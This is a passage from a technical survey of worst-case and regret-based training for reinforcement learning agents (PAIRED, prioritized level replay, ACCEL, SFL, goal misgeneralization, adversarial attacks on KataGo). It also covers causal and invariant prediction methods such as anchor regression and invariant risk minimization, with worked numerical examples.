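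*Domain randomization* draws the environment's properties, such as friction, mass or the position of obstacles, at random from a fixed distribution instead of having an adversary choose them, and trains the agent to do well on average. Impossible environments waste training time only as often as the distribution produces them. The drawback, as in ordinary training, is that a rare environment hardly affects the average.

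Changing the distribution may not solve this. Dennis and colleagues describe a case with one reliable policy and five others that do better on average. For example, the reliable policy might score 75 in each of five environments, while each of the others scores 100 in four environments and 0 in the fifth, a different one for each policy. The five unreliable policies then have a mean score of 80 under any weighting of the environments, so at least one of them always has a higher expected score than the reliable policy. The largest regret is 25 for the reliable policy and 100 for each of the others, so minimax regret selects the reliable one.

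### Why maximizing the worst return fails

Suppose the uncertainty set holds three environments, and C is impossible:

| | A | B | C | Worst return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible return | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 | | |
| Policy 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Policy 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

Both policies have a worst return of 0, so the worst-return rule can't choose between them. An adversary trained to lower the return would always present C, where the agent's actions make no difference and it learns nothing. Regret in C is zero for every policy, so a search for high regret ignores it. Minimax regret selects policy 2, whose largest shortfall is 0.3, in A. (The average return would favour policy 1 if A were more than twice as common as B.)

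The worst-return rule can also prefer a useless policy. In an example from Dennis and colleagues, one policy scores 0 in both of two environments, and another scores 100 in the first and −1 in the second. The rule selects the first policy because its worst score is 0 rather than −1.

### PAIRED: estimating regret with a second learner

Dennis and colleagues call the general problem *unsupervised environment design*. A developer supplies an environment with some features left open, such as the positions of the walls in a maze. Each way of filling them in is a *level*. A design method is a rule that takes the agent's current policy and returns a distribution of levels to train on next. Domain randomization returns the same distribution every time, while an adversary returns levels on which the current policy does poorly.

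Choosing levels by regret requires knowing the best possible return on each one, which is usually too hard to compute. Their method, PAIRED, estimates it with a second learner. It trains three networks together, and one round on a maze goes as follows:

1. The designer places the starting point, the goal and then the blocks, one at a time.
2. The learner and the second learner each attempt the maze several times.
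3. The estimated regret is the second learner's best return minus the learner's average return.
4. The learner updates its policy to lower this estimate, and the designer and second learner update theirs to raise it.

If the second learner's returns are 0, 0.6 and 0.8 and the first learner's are 0, 0.2 and 0.4, the estimated regret is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the goal is walled off, both learners get zero return and the estimated regret is zero, so the designer has no incentive to build impossible mazes.

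The designer also has a reason to start with easy mazes, because a faster solution earns a higher return. Suppose the learner fails in both a short maze and a long one, while the second learner earns 0.9 in the short maze and 0.5 in the long one. The short maze has the higher estimated regret, so the designer favours it until the learner can solve it. The long maze then becomes the better choice. Training therefore tends to move from easy levels to hard ones without anyone planning the order.

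### What the equilibrium guarantees

Dennis and colleagues proved that the learner has a minimax regret policy if training reaches an equilibrium where no network can do better by changing its own policy alone, and the designer and second learner can't do better by changing theirs together. The proof treats the designer and second learner as a single player in a zero-sum game against the learner, and that player's payoff is the regret.

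The second condition rules out a deadlock between the designer and the second learner. Suppose neither learner can solve mazes with locked doors, although the second learner could learn to. The designer gains nothing by building such a maze, because the estimated regret would be zero, and the second learner gains nothing by practising for mazes that never appear. Neither can improve alone, but by changing together they could expose a weakness in the learner. Without this joint condition, the theory guarantees only that the learner does at least as well as the second learner on every level.

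A separate theorem gives conditions under which a minimax regret policy succeeds on every level where success is possible. Some single policy must be able to do this, and the gap between the worst success and the best failure must be larger than the range of returns within either group. If successes earn between 0.7 and 1 and failures earn 0, a policy that succeeds on every solvable level has a regret of at most 0.3. Failing on a solvable level gives a regret of at least 0.7, so a minimax regret policy will not fail on any of them.

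The condition on the gap is necessary. Suppose the best possible returns on two levels are 1 and 0.3, and any return above zero counts as success. A slow policy that earns 0.3 on both levels succeeds on both but has a largest regret of 0.7. A policy that earns 1 on the first level and fails the second with a return of 0 has a largest regret of 0.3, so minimax regret selects it over the slow policy.

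Real training stops before reaching an exact optimum, so *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies policies that are only close to optimal. In its example, a mouse looks for cheese that usually lies in the top-left corner of a maze. If the cheese is somewhere else in 1% of training mazes and returns run from 0 to 1, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Domain randomization that gets within 0.01 of the best average return may therefore produce this mouse. If the cheese is elsewhere in every maze after training, the mouse may never find it.

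An adversary that seeks high regret would keep choosing levels where the cheese is away from the corner. A policy that can see the whole level could in principle act perfectly on every level, so the lowest possible maximum regret is zero. A policy whose maximum regret is within 0.01 of that minimum has a regret of at most 0.01 on any level, and therefore on any mixture of levels. This bound gets worse in proportion to how far the adversary falls short of finding the highest regret.

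The guarantee is weaker when the agent can't observe everything about the level it is in. Suppose two levels look the same, but a prize worth 1 is behind the left door in one and the right door in the other. The agent has one try, so no policy can keep its largest regret below 0.5. Minimax regret then doesn't distinguish between a policy that is perfect on all other levels and one with a regret of 0.4 on each of them.

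These results describe the end point of training, and Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that several networks learning at once may never reach it. The results also hold only for levels that the open features can produce, so a designer that can place only walls won't prepare the agent for ice on the floor.

### Replaying and editing levels

A designer network is hard to train because it places many blocks before it gets any reward, which makes it difficult to tell which blocks made a level useful. It also tends to produce levels that are too similar, according to *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026). *Prioritized level replay* (PLR), introduced in 2021, uses no designer network. It generates levels at random and stores the ones with the highest estimated regret. At each step, it either replays a stored level or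 tries a new random one, with fixed probabilities, and the agent trains on both kinds.

One way to score a level is to compare the highest return the agent has ever achieved on it with the return its network currently expects. If the agent once earned 0.8 and the network now predicts 0.5 on average, the score is 0.3. (How closely such scores follow true regret is a separate problem.)

The robust variant of PLR trains the agent only on replayed levels and runs it on new random levels only to score them. This discards some experience but brings training closer to the game in the equilibrium theorem, where the agent plays only levels chosen for their regret. The original version also trains on new levels, so if they made up half of all steps, half of its training would be domain randomization.

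Both versions depend on the random generator to produce useful levels. Mead and colleagues give the example of mazes with a key and a locked door. In most random mazes the agent can walk around the door, so it never needs the key. The few mazes where the door blocks the only path require a new skill, and random sampling produces them less often as mazes get larger.

ACCEL, a 2022 method, makes small edits, such as moving one object, to levels the agent has just replayed. It scores the edited levels and keeps those with high estimated regret. If a stored maze has a locked door with a gap beside it, adding one block in the gap can make the key necessary. Over many edits, even very simple levels can become complicated. The edits are random, so ACCEL doesn't learn which kinds are useful.

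Mead and colleagues return to a designer network but let it build the level while the agent explores. Each time the agent sees a new area, the designer fills in only that area. The designer can then receive a reward for each part of the level soon after building it, and it never has to place blocks that the agent doesn't see.

### Designing tasks and levels together

The methods described so far vary the level but keep the task fixed. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) presents ATLAS, a system that varies both. A task in ATLAS is a short sequence of instructions, such as "go to a ball, then to a red square." ATLAS represents the task as a *reward machine*, a diagram whose states record how much of the task the agent has done. The agent's network receives this diagram along with its view of the level, and the agent earns a reward of 1 only when it completes the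 whole task.

Random pairs of tasks and levels are often impossible, for example when the task is to open a red door and the level has no doors. If each instruction is feasible in a third of random levels, independently of the others, a task with five instructions is feasible in only one level out of 243. Choosing only instructions about objects in the level helps, but the key to a door may still be out of reach.

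ATLAS applies robust PLR and ACCEL to pairs of levels and tasks. The ACCEL version can edit the level by adding a room or moving an object, and it can edit the task by changing, adding or removing a step. It can also make new problems from failed attempts. If the agent reaches the ball but not the red square, one edit shortens the task to "go to a ball", making an easier problem in the same level. Another edit starts a new problem from the point the agent had reached, with only the red square left to find. In one experiment, every generated level had one room and one object and every generated task had one step, so harder problems could only come from edits.

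Furelos-Blanco and colleagues also mention methods in which a language model writes the code for new tasks or environments. These methods allow a much wider range of problems than moving objects around a grid, but tasks stated in natural language can be ambiguous. A reward machine defines exactly what counts as success, which makes it easier to measure progress and estimate regret.

Panaganti and colleagues' method for training language models on reasoning problems has a related aim, but it reweights existing problems rather than designing new ones.

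## How well do agents trained against an adversary handle new situations?

Agents trained on levels selected for high regret usually solve more unseen mazes than agents trained with domain randomization. The advantage shrinks when domain randomization gets more training, and on some tasks it disappears. One reason is that the methods can only estimate regret, and common estimates favour levels the agent has already mastered.

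### Tests on unseen levels

The standard test uses 12 mazes that the agent doesn't train on, most of them designed by people. The agent sees only a small area in front of it. Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, and Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, each proposed a new way of scoring levels and compared it with older methods on nearly the same mazes. The table shows the average share of attempts that succeeded:

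| Training method | TRACED comparison, 20,000 updates | PACE comparison, 30,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 41% | 60% |
| Original PLR | not tested | 70% |
| Robust PLR | 65% | 65% |
| ACCEL | 60% | 65% |
| TRACED, after only 10,000 updates | 66% | not tested |
| PACE | not tested | 83% |

Domain randomization did 19 points better in the second comparison, where it had three times as much experience. The software also differed, so the extra experience may not explain the whole gain. The margin also depends on whether training is measured in updates or hours. After 10,000 updates each, TRACED led domain randomization by 66% to 23%. But domain randomization completes 20,000 updates in 12.4 hours, while TRACED needs 13.8 hours for 10,000. With similar training time, TRACED's lead falls from 43 points to 25.

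The averages also hide large differences between mazes. In one labyrinth, TRACED succeeded 96% of the time, while domain randomization succeeded 18% of the time even with twice as many updates. In a maze with a small corridor, domain randomization reached 74%, TRACED 49% and ACCEL 22%. PACE's lead may be somewhat overstated because Yuan and colleagues used the 12 test mazes to choose their settings.

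Agents succeed less often on much larger mazes. On random mazes of 51 by 51 squares, agents trained with TRACED succeeded 27% of the time, and those trained with domain randomization 2%. On mazes of 100 by 100 squares, no method in that comparison exceeded 14%. PACE reached 72% on the 51-by-51 mazes after its longer training.

Cho and colleagues also trained a simulated two-legged walker. The designer could vary terrain features such as ground roughness, stairs, pits and stump height. After 10,000 updates, walkers trained with domain randomization succeeded in 6% of attempts across six unseen terrains, compared with 29% for ACCEL and 36% for TRACED. Walkers trained with TRACED always succeeded on the basic terrain, but they succeeded in only 3% of attempts on stairs and 2% on pits, although the designer could produce both.

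In other tasks, the older regret-based methods had no advantage over domain randomization. Yuan and colleagues tested agents in Craftax, a survival game with a large world to explore. Average reward over 20 test worlds, which they also used to choose settings, was 27.7 for domain randomization, between 22.7 and 25.4 for the two versions of PLR and ACCEL, and 31.2 for PACE. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) used simulated wheeled robots that steer by laser range readings, a task closer to driving. When four robots shared a map, the regret-based methods of the time did no better than domain randomization.

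### Why the usual estimates favour solved levels

PLR and ACCEL mostly use one of two scores. The first, from the previous section, is the agent's highest return on a level minus the return its network predicts. The second, called *positive value loss*, averages the pleasant surprises in an episode:

$$\frac1T\sum_t\max(0,\,A_t)$$

Here $A_t$ estimates how much better the rest of the episode went than the network predicted at step $t$.

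Suppose the agent always fails on one level, where the best policy would earn 1, so its true regret is 1. Its highest return is 0. If the network predicts 0.1, the first score is −0.1, and the second is about zero because the agent never did better than predicted. On another level, the agent always earns the best possible return of 0.9, but the network predicts only 0.7 because its input doesn't show the whole maze. The regret is zero, but the first score is 0.2 and the second is positive. Both scores are therefore higher on the second level, where the agent has nothing left to learn.

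Rutherford and colleagues found this pattern in practice. They collected 2,500 robot-navigation levels, spread evenly from those the agent never solved to those it always solved. The first score rose slightly with the success rate and did not correlate with how much the agent could still learn. Positive value loss did a little better, but was so noisy that it ranked many solved levels alongside useful ones. Averaged over training, the agent already succeeded 84% to 97% of the time on the levels that PLR and ACCEL had stored.

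Their alternative, *Sampling for Learnability* (SFL), scores a level by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate on it. The first factor is the chance that an attempt succeeds and gives the agent something to learn from, and the second is how much the agent can still improve. The score is 0.25 for a level the agent solves half the time, 0.09 for one it solves 90% of the time, and zero for one it always or never solves. In the robot task, SFL drew 5,000 random levels, tried the current policy on each, and kept the 100 with the highest scores. It trained the agent on those for 50 updates and then drew a new set.

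To measure robustness, Rutherford and colleagues ran each trained agent on 10,000 random solvable levels and picked the ones where it did worst. They then ran it again on those levels, so that bad luck in the first round wouldn't affect the result. With a single robot, all the methods had similar average success, but SFL did better on the worst levels. SFL also did better on the worst mazes, though most methods were about equally good on the standard hand-designed mazes, so those standard tests can miss differences in robustness.

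The problem seems to be the estimates of regret rather than regret itself. When the researchers gave the agent only solvable levels and scored each by its failure rate, which is close to true regret in this task, the results matched SFL's. When they also allowed unsolvable levels, the same score worked poorly because it ranked those levels highly.

SFL gives a level that requires a completely new skill the same score as an impossible level, because the agent's success rate is zero on both. It also needs tasks with a clear success or failure, and many extra trial runs.

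### Newer ways to score a level

TRACED scores a level by adding a second term to positive value loss, the error of a separate network that learns to predict the agent's next observation. It also favours levels when training on them seems to help with others, judged by how much the estimated regret of the replayed levels falls afterward.

Most of the benefit came from the prediction error. After 10,000 updates, ACCEL succeeded 49% of the time on the 12 mazes. Adding only the prediction error raised this to 65%, while adding only the measure of how much a level helps with other levels lowered it to 40%. Adding both raised it to 70%.

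Cho and colleagues prove that prediction error limits one part of the gap between positive value loss and true regret. They conclude that adding the error, with the right weight, gives a better worst-case bound on the estimate. But the gap can be smaller than its upper limit. If the gap is zero and the limit is 0.5, adding 0.5 makes the estimate worse. A level full of random events would also be hard to predict even for an agent that plays it perfectly, and Cho and colleagues acknowledge that randomness can make the error term noisy. The experiments support TRACED better than the proof does. They show faster learning but not better final performance, because the paper doesn't report TRACED's results after 20,000 updates.

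Mead and colleagues look for episodes that start well and then go wrong. Suppose an agent's expected return is 0.3 at the start of a maze and rises to 0.8 when it happens to walk towards the goal. The agent then turns the wrong way and fails. If the maze has no randomness and these expectations are correct, the agent could average a return of 0.8 (ignoring discounting) by repeating its first moves and then following its usual policy. The best policy does at least as well, so the regret is at least 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Their score, *maximised negative advantage*, averages estimates of this kind over the episode.

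The network's predictions can be too high on impossible levels, so the method scores any level the agent has never solved as zero. This removes impossible levels but also solvable ones that the agent cannot yet solve, much as SFL does.

The new score improved both PLR and ACCEL. In mazes with a key and a locked door, PLR did extremely poorly with either of the older scores, and SFL also did poorly. With the new score, PLR was the best of the existing level-selection methods. Mead and colleagues' own designer, which builds the maze as the agent explores, did even better, and its lead grew as the training mazes were enlarged from 13 by 13 squares to 21 by 21. Training with it takes about four times as long.

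PACE doesn't estimate regret at all. It makes a trial update on a level and measures how far the policy's parameters $\theta$ move. If the update is a small gradient step of size $\alpha$, the parameters change by $\alpha$ times the gradient, so the expected return $J$ on that level rises by about

$$J(\theta_{\text{new}})-J(\theta_{\text{old}})\approx\frac1\alpha\,\|\theta_{\text{new}}-\theta_{\text{old}}\|^2$$

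For example, if $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the gradient has length 2, the parameters move by 0.2 and the return should rise by about 0.4. Yuan and colleagues present this only as motivation, because real updates are more complicated. An update from a few episodes can also be large by chance, in which case the parameters move a long way without the agent learning much.

PACE and SFL both try to select levels where the agent can make progress now. The equilibrium guarantee for minimax regret doesn't cover either method, so the case for their robustness depends on test results.

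### Regret that no policy can remove

Even perfect regret estimates can misdirect training when some regret is unavoidable, as in the previous section's example of a prize behind one of two doors. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) show in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that an adversary will keep returning to levels with unavoidable regret, a problem they call *regret stagnation*.

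In one example, some levels are T-shaped mazes where the goal is at the end of one arm, but the agent can't see which. The agent earns 1 for choosing the correct arm and −1 for choosing the wrong one. Guessing earns 0 on average, so the regret is 1, and no policy can guarantee less. The other levels are ordinary mazes with a reward of at most 0.9, so even an agent that fails all of them has a regret of at most 0.9. An adversary that maximizes regret therefore presents only T-mazes, and the agent may never learn to solve ordinary ones.

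The refinement repeats the game in rounds:

1. Find a minimax regret policy over all levels, and note which levels the adversary uses.
2. Fix the agent's behaviour in every sequence of observations and actions that can occur on those levels.
3. Remove those levels and play again over the rest, changing the agent's behaviour only in other situations.
4. Repeat until no levels remain.

Beukman and colleagues proved that this keeps the original guarantee and that no new round raises the largest regret on the remaining levels. But the fixed behaviour may prevent the agent from doing as well on those levels as it otherwise could.

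They tested the idea in a game with 64 levers, one of which is correct. The agent could see the correct lever on some levels but not on others, and the rewards and penalties were ten times larger when it was hidden. Random guessing on a hidden level has a regret of about 19.7, whereas a wrong choice on a visible level has a regret of only 2. Robust PLR, using exact regret, trained almost entirely on hidden levels and failed on visible ones. The refined method solved every visible level and matched robust PLR on hidden ones, where both could only guess. In a similar experiment with a simulated four-legged robot, average return after training was −50 for robust PLR and 257 for the refined method.

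These experiments were built to have unavoidable regret. Beukman and colleagues say stagnation hasn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because one policy can do well on every level and partly because the usual regret estimates are inaccurate. Better estimates could make stagnation more common. The refined method also requires knowing which situations can arise on each level, which is impractical in a complicated environment.

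### When the agent learns the wrong goal

An agent can navigate unfamiliar mazes well and still pursue the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied when training allows this. A *proxy goal* leads to the same behaviour as the true goal on most training levels. For example, going to the top-left corner is a proxy for reaching the cheese if the cheese is usually there. We call a level *telling* if an agent that pursues the proxy goal perfectly may lose more than some amount $C$ of the true goal's return.

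Their first theorem generalizes the previous section's example of a mouse that always runs to the corner. If returns run from 0 to 1 and telling levels make up at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of training, some policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere is within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return. If telling levels later make up a fraction $\beta$ of the levels the agent meets, this policy falls short of the best average return by more than $\beta C$, which is 0.72 when $\beta = 0.9$ and $C = 0.8$. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a policy.

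The second theorem, described in the previous section, guarantees that near-optimal minimax regret training rules out such a policy when the agent can see the whole level. In practice, this guarantee applies only if training can include levels that would reveal such a policy and the reward is correct on those levels. For example, the theorem does not help if the designer rewards the mouse for reaching the corner.

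The experiments varied the share of telling levels in the random generator from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. They then tested agents on telling levels only:

| Game | True goal | Proxy goal | Share domain randomization needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
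| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

Below these shares, domain randomization produced agents that competently pursued the proxy goal. In the corner game, robust PLR and ACCEL both generalized correctly when only 1% of levels were telling, and some versions did so at lower shares. As the theory predicts, these methods replayed telling levels far more often than the generator produced them.

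The success of the regret-based methods depended on how regret was estimated. One estimate used a program that computed the best possible return on each level, and with it ACCEL learned the true goal in all three games at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000. The other estimate used the highest return the agent had achieved so far, and robust PLR with this estimate was the least reliable of the regret-based methods.

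In the keys game, ACCEL with the second estimate did worse than domain randomization. Most training levels had three keys and ten chests, while telling levels had ten keys and three chests. With so few chests, the agent rarely achieved a high return on a telling level by chance. The estimated regret for these levels was therefore too low, so ACCEL filled its store with others.

When the generator produced no telling levels, there were none to replay. ACCEL's edits didn't help in the main experiments because the researchers had designed them never to turn an ordinary level into a telling one. In a further experiment where edits could do this, ACCEL prevented the failure even when it started with no telling levels.

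### Go programs and trained opponents

In a board game, the opponent is part of the environment. KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human player, learned mostly by playing itself. Researchers then trained adversaries to beat it. These won most of their games with *cyclic* attacks, which work because KataGo misjudges stones arranged in a ring.

KataGo's developers responded with adversarial training. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of its practice games from hand-written positions based on the attack, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent as players found new variants. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the retrained program against newly trained adversaries. One of them beat the strongest KataGo network from the end of 2023 in 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. It led KataGo into repeatedly giving away two stones, a different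 method from the cyclic attack. The new attack was less effective when KataGo searched much longer, but a human expert could reproduce it. Newly trained adversaries could also beat the other defences the study tested, including repeated rounds of adversarial training.

The rules of Go define every possible game exactly, so training could have included the positions that the new adversary used, but neither self-play nor the hand-written positions covered them well enough. In the cheese experiments that had no telling levels, by contrast, the designer had no way to produce them. Agents trained in these ways can be robust to levels that their designer can both express and find, but the tests give little reason to expect robustness to other levels.

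## When does a wide uncertainty set force a predictor to use causes?

A predictor can do well by relying on a variable that is correlated with its target but doesn't cause it. In simple linear problems, we can calculate how much the predictor with the best worst-case performance still relies on such a variable. The amount depends on how far the uncertainty set extends and in which directions.

### Causal models and interventions

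Suppose $X$ has a standard normal distribution and $Y$ equals $X$ plus standard normal noise. We get the same joint distribution if we draw $Y$ first, with variance 2, and set $X$ to $Y/2$ plus noise with variance 1/2. But if someone forces $X$ to equal 3, the mean of $Y$ rises to 3 in the first case and stays at 0 in the second. *Causality and Generalizability* (Jakobsen, 2021) emphasizes that we can't predict the effect of such an intervention from observational data without causal assumptions.

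A *structural causal model* supplies these assumptions. It has one equation per variable, which computes that variable from its direct causes and random noise. An *intervention* replaces one or more of the equations and leaves the others unchanged. Each intervention produces a new distribution, so the distributions from a set of interventions can serve as an uncertainty set.

### The causal predictor as a minimax solution

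The economist Trygve Haavelmo realized in 1943 that the relation between a target and its direct causes stays the same when other parts of the system change. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) connects this to worst-case risk over all environments that neither act directly on the target nor change how it depends on its causes. The linear predictor with the smallest worst-case squared error over these environments uses the causal coefficients. According to *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023), Meinshausen (2018) showed in *Causality from a Distributional Robustness Point of View* that this solution is unique in the linear case if interventions on all the other variables can be arbitrarily strong. The 2023 paper extends the result to nonlinear predictors.

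For example, let $X_1$ be a patient's exposure to a virus, $Y$ the severity of the illness, and $X_2$ a thermometer reading:

$$X_1=\varepsilon_1\qquad Y=X_1+\varepsilon_Y\qquad X_2=Y+\varepsilon_2+v$$

The noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The shift $v$ is a calibration error that is the same for every patient and lies between $-V$ and $V$. If we predict $Y$ by $aX_1+bX_2$, the prediction misses by

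$$(1-a-b)X_1+(1-b)\varepsilon_Y-b\,\varepsilon_2-b\,v$$

Setting $a=1-b$ removes the first term without affecting the others. The mean squared error is then largest when the shift has size $V$:

$$(1-b)^2+b^2(1+V^2)$$

Its derivative is zero when $1-b=b(1+V^2)$, so the best weights are

$$b=\frac{1}{2+V^2}\qquad\qquad a=1-b$$

The last column of the table shows the worst-case error of least squares fitted to data without shifts. This fit gives each input a weight of 1/2.

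| Largest shift | Weight on effect $X_2$ | Weight on cause $X_1$ | Error without a shift | Worst-case error | Worst-case error of least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1/11 | 10/11 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 2.75 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Unlimited |

The causal predictor, which uses only $X_1$, has an error of 1 however badly the thermometer is calibrated. If no shift occurs, that is twice the error of least squares. The causal predictor has a smaller worst-case error than least squares only if the shift can exceed about 1.4. For any finite limit on the shift, the predictor with the smallest worst-case error still gives the thermometer some weight.

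Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues proved in *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) that a minimax predictor's worst-case error is no higher than the causal predictor's if the real interventions lie inside the chosen set. If they lie outside it, the minimax predictor's error can be much higher. With weights chosen for shifts of up to 1, the error exceeds 1 once the shift exceeds 2, and reaches 11.7 at a shift of 10.

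They also proved that a single intervention can be enough to make the causal predictor a minimax solution, but it has to make the inputs independent of the unobserved influences on the target. Suppose a clerical error gives each patient the thermometer reading of another patient chosen at random. The readings keep the same distribution but no longer carry any information about the patient's illness. No predictor can then have an error below 1, and least squares has an error of 2. The causal predictor has an error of 1 both here and under every calibration shift, so no predictor has a smaller worst-case error over a set that includes the mix-up.

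An uncertainty set can therefore lead a predictor to use causes without containing extreme values, as long as it includes a case where the shortcut carries no information. Group DRO's set for Waterbirds includes one, because weighting the four groups equally removes the correlation between bird type and background, whereas small pixel changes leave that correlation intact.

### When the target's own mechanism changes

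The theorem's most important assumption is that interventions don't change the target's mechanism. Suppose instead that the thermometer is reliable but the effect of $X_1$ on $Y$ may change from 1 to −1. After the change, the causal predictor learned beforehand has an error of 5. The best worst-case predictor ignores $X_1$ and gives $X_2$ a weight of 2/3, for an error of 0.67 whether the effect of $X_1$ is 1 or −1. Here a wide uncertainty set leads to a predictor that uses only an effect of the target.

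Changes in a hidden cause of the target create a similar problem. *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (Oberst, Thams and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an unrecorded factor, such as smoking, affects both a patient's current health and a later outcome. Suppose one extra unit of this factor raises the health measure by 1 and the outcome by 3, of which only 1 comes through current health. As the factor's range of variation grows without limit, the best weight on current health approaches 3, although the causal effect of current health is 1. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2019) includes an example where the causal predictor does worse than least squares for every size of shift in a hidden variable.

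Even when the causal predictor is the minimax solution, it can be hard to learn from data. Christiansen and colleagues show that if interventions push inputs outside their training range, learning it requires strong assumptions about how the function continues there, for example that it is a straight line.

### Anchor regression: guarding against limited shifts

*Distributional robustness of K-class estimators and the PULSE* (2020) describes least squares and the causal coefficients as the two ends of a spectrum of minimax predictors. Anchor regression covers much of the range between them. It uses an *anchor* $A$, a variable such as the hospital that supplied the data, which nothing else in the model influences. Let $r$ be the prediction error and $P_Ar$ the part of it that a linear function of the anchor can predict. The method minimizes

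$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-P_Ar)^2\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(P_Ar)^2\big]$$

With $\gamma=1$ this is least squares, and larger values penalize errors that differ systematically between hospitals. Rothenhäusler and colleagues proved that, in linear models, the objective equals the worst-case error over a set of shifts. These shifts move the variables in the same directions as the anchor did in training, with a mean square up to $\gamma$ times as large.

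Suppose that half the training data come from a hospital whose thermometers read 1 too high, and half from one whose thermometers read 1 too low. The part of the error that the hospital predicts has a mean square of $b^2$, so the objective is

$$(1-b)^2+b^2+\gamma b^2$$

This is the earlier worst-case error with $V^2=\gamma$. Setting $\gamma=9$ guards against calibration errors of up to 3 and gives the thermometer a weight of 1/11. Least squares on the same data gives it a weight of 1/3, which would be 1/2 if the training data didn't contain shifts of size 1.

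The result is different if the hospitals' thermometers agree but their patients differ in exposure, $X_1$. A change in $X_1$ passes through $Y$ to $X_2$, and when the two weights add up to 1, the prediction changes by as much as the target. The hospital then predicts none of the error, so the thermometer keeps a weight of 1/2 however large $\gamma$ is. A predictor can therefore keep using a shortcut even under unlimited shifts, if those shifts never make the shortcut fail.

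Small shifts in the right direction don't remove the thermometer from the best predictor either. With calibration errors of at most 0.1, the best weight on it is 0.498. An adversary who could choose the direction of the shift separately for each patient after seeing the prediction error, as in adversarial training, would lower the weight more, but with normally distributed noise it would still be about 0.47.

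The guarantee also weakens if the anchor is measured with noise. If noise makes up half the variance of the recorded anchor, a penalty meant to cover nine times the training variation covers only five times, according to a formula from Oberst and colleagues. In the thermometer example, the weight would be 1/7 instead of 1/11. One noisy measurement generally isn't enough to calculate the lost protection, but two sufficiently different ones can restore the original guarantee.

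### Learning invariance from a few environments

Engineers can rarely collect data under unlimited interventions, so they may instead look for relations that stay the same across the environments they have, and hope that they are causal. *Invariant causal prediction*, which Jonas Peters and colleagues introduced in 2016, tests which sets of inputs have the same relation to the target in every environment and keeps only the inputs that appear in all the sets that pass. Bühlmann describes a test on yeast, with one environment of unaltered cells and another of cells that each lacked one gene. Among 6,170 genes, the method found only eight significant effects, and held-out experiments confirmed six of them.

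This approach needs inputs that are plausible causes, and individual pixels are not. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposed learning the inputs as well as the predictor. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) learns a representation of the data for which the same final predictor is optimal in every training environment. A representation that discards everything also meets this condition, so IRM minimizes average error among the representations that meet it.

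Their main example has the same three variables as the thermometer problem, but the noise in $X_1$ and $Y$ has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Least squares on both $X_1$ and $X_2$ gives $X_2$ a weight of 0.909 in the first environment and 0.952 in the second. If the predictor uses only $X_1$, the best weight is 1 in both environments, so IRM should select that predictor.

DRO over the same two environments does not force the predictor to use causes. The noisier environment has the higher error, so DRO gives $X_2$ a weight of 0.952, slightly more than the 0.938 that least squares gives it on the pooled data. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, any solution to such a worst-case problem is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the environments' errors. Reweighting the training environments therefore won't stop the predictor from using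 a shortcut that works well in all of them.

Checking whether a predictor is optimal in every environment is too hard for deep networks, so the practical version, IRMv1, uses a penalty:

$$\min_f\;\sum_e\Big[R_e(f)+\lambda\Big(\tfrac{d}{dw}R_e(w f)\Big|_{w=1}\Big)^2\Big]$$

The penalty is zero if multiplying all the predictions by a constant slightly above or below 1 would not lower the error in any environment.

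Arjovsky and colleagues tested invariant risk minimization (IRM) on coloured MNIST digits. The task was to tell low digits from high ones, but a quarter of the labels were wrong, so shape alone could give at most 75% accuracy. Colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test, while IRM reached 70.8% and 66.9%. A network given only greyscale images reached 73.0% in the test.

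### Why invariant risk minimization often fails

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced this task to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. In one version, shape matches the label 90% of the time. The table compares the losses of ordinary training, a predictor that uses only shape, and the predictor that minimizes the training loss while keeping IRMv1's penalty at exactly zero:

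| Environment | Colour matches label | Ordinary training | Shape only | Zero IRMv1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 80% | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Training | 75% | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Test | 10% | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

The zero-penalty predictor does worse in the test environment than a predictor from ordinary training. Adding more environments of this kind wouldn't help, because its penalty is zero whatever share of the colours match, including in the test environment. The penalty only measures whether rescaling the predictions would improve them, and it can be zero for a predictor that uses colour.

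IRM has also had disappointing results on more realistic data. In the DomainBed comparison, it was among the methods that failed to beat ordinary training by more than a point. Guo, Zhang and colleagues found in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* that IRM's performance can fall sharply when the misleading correlation is strong.

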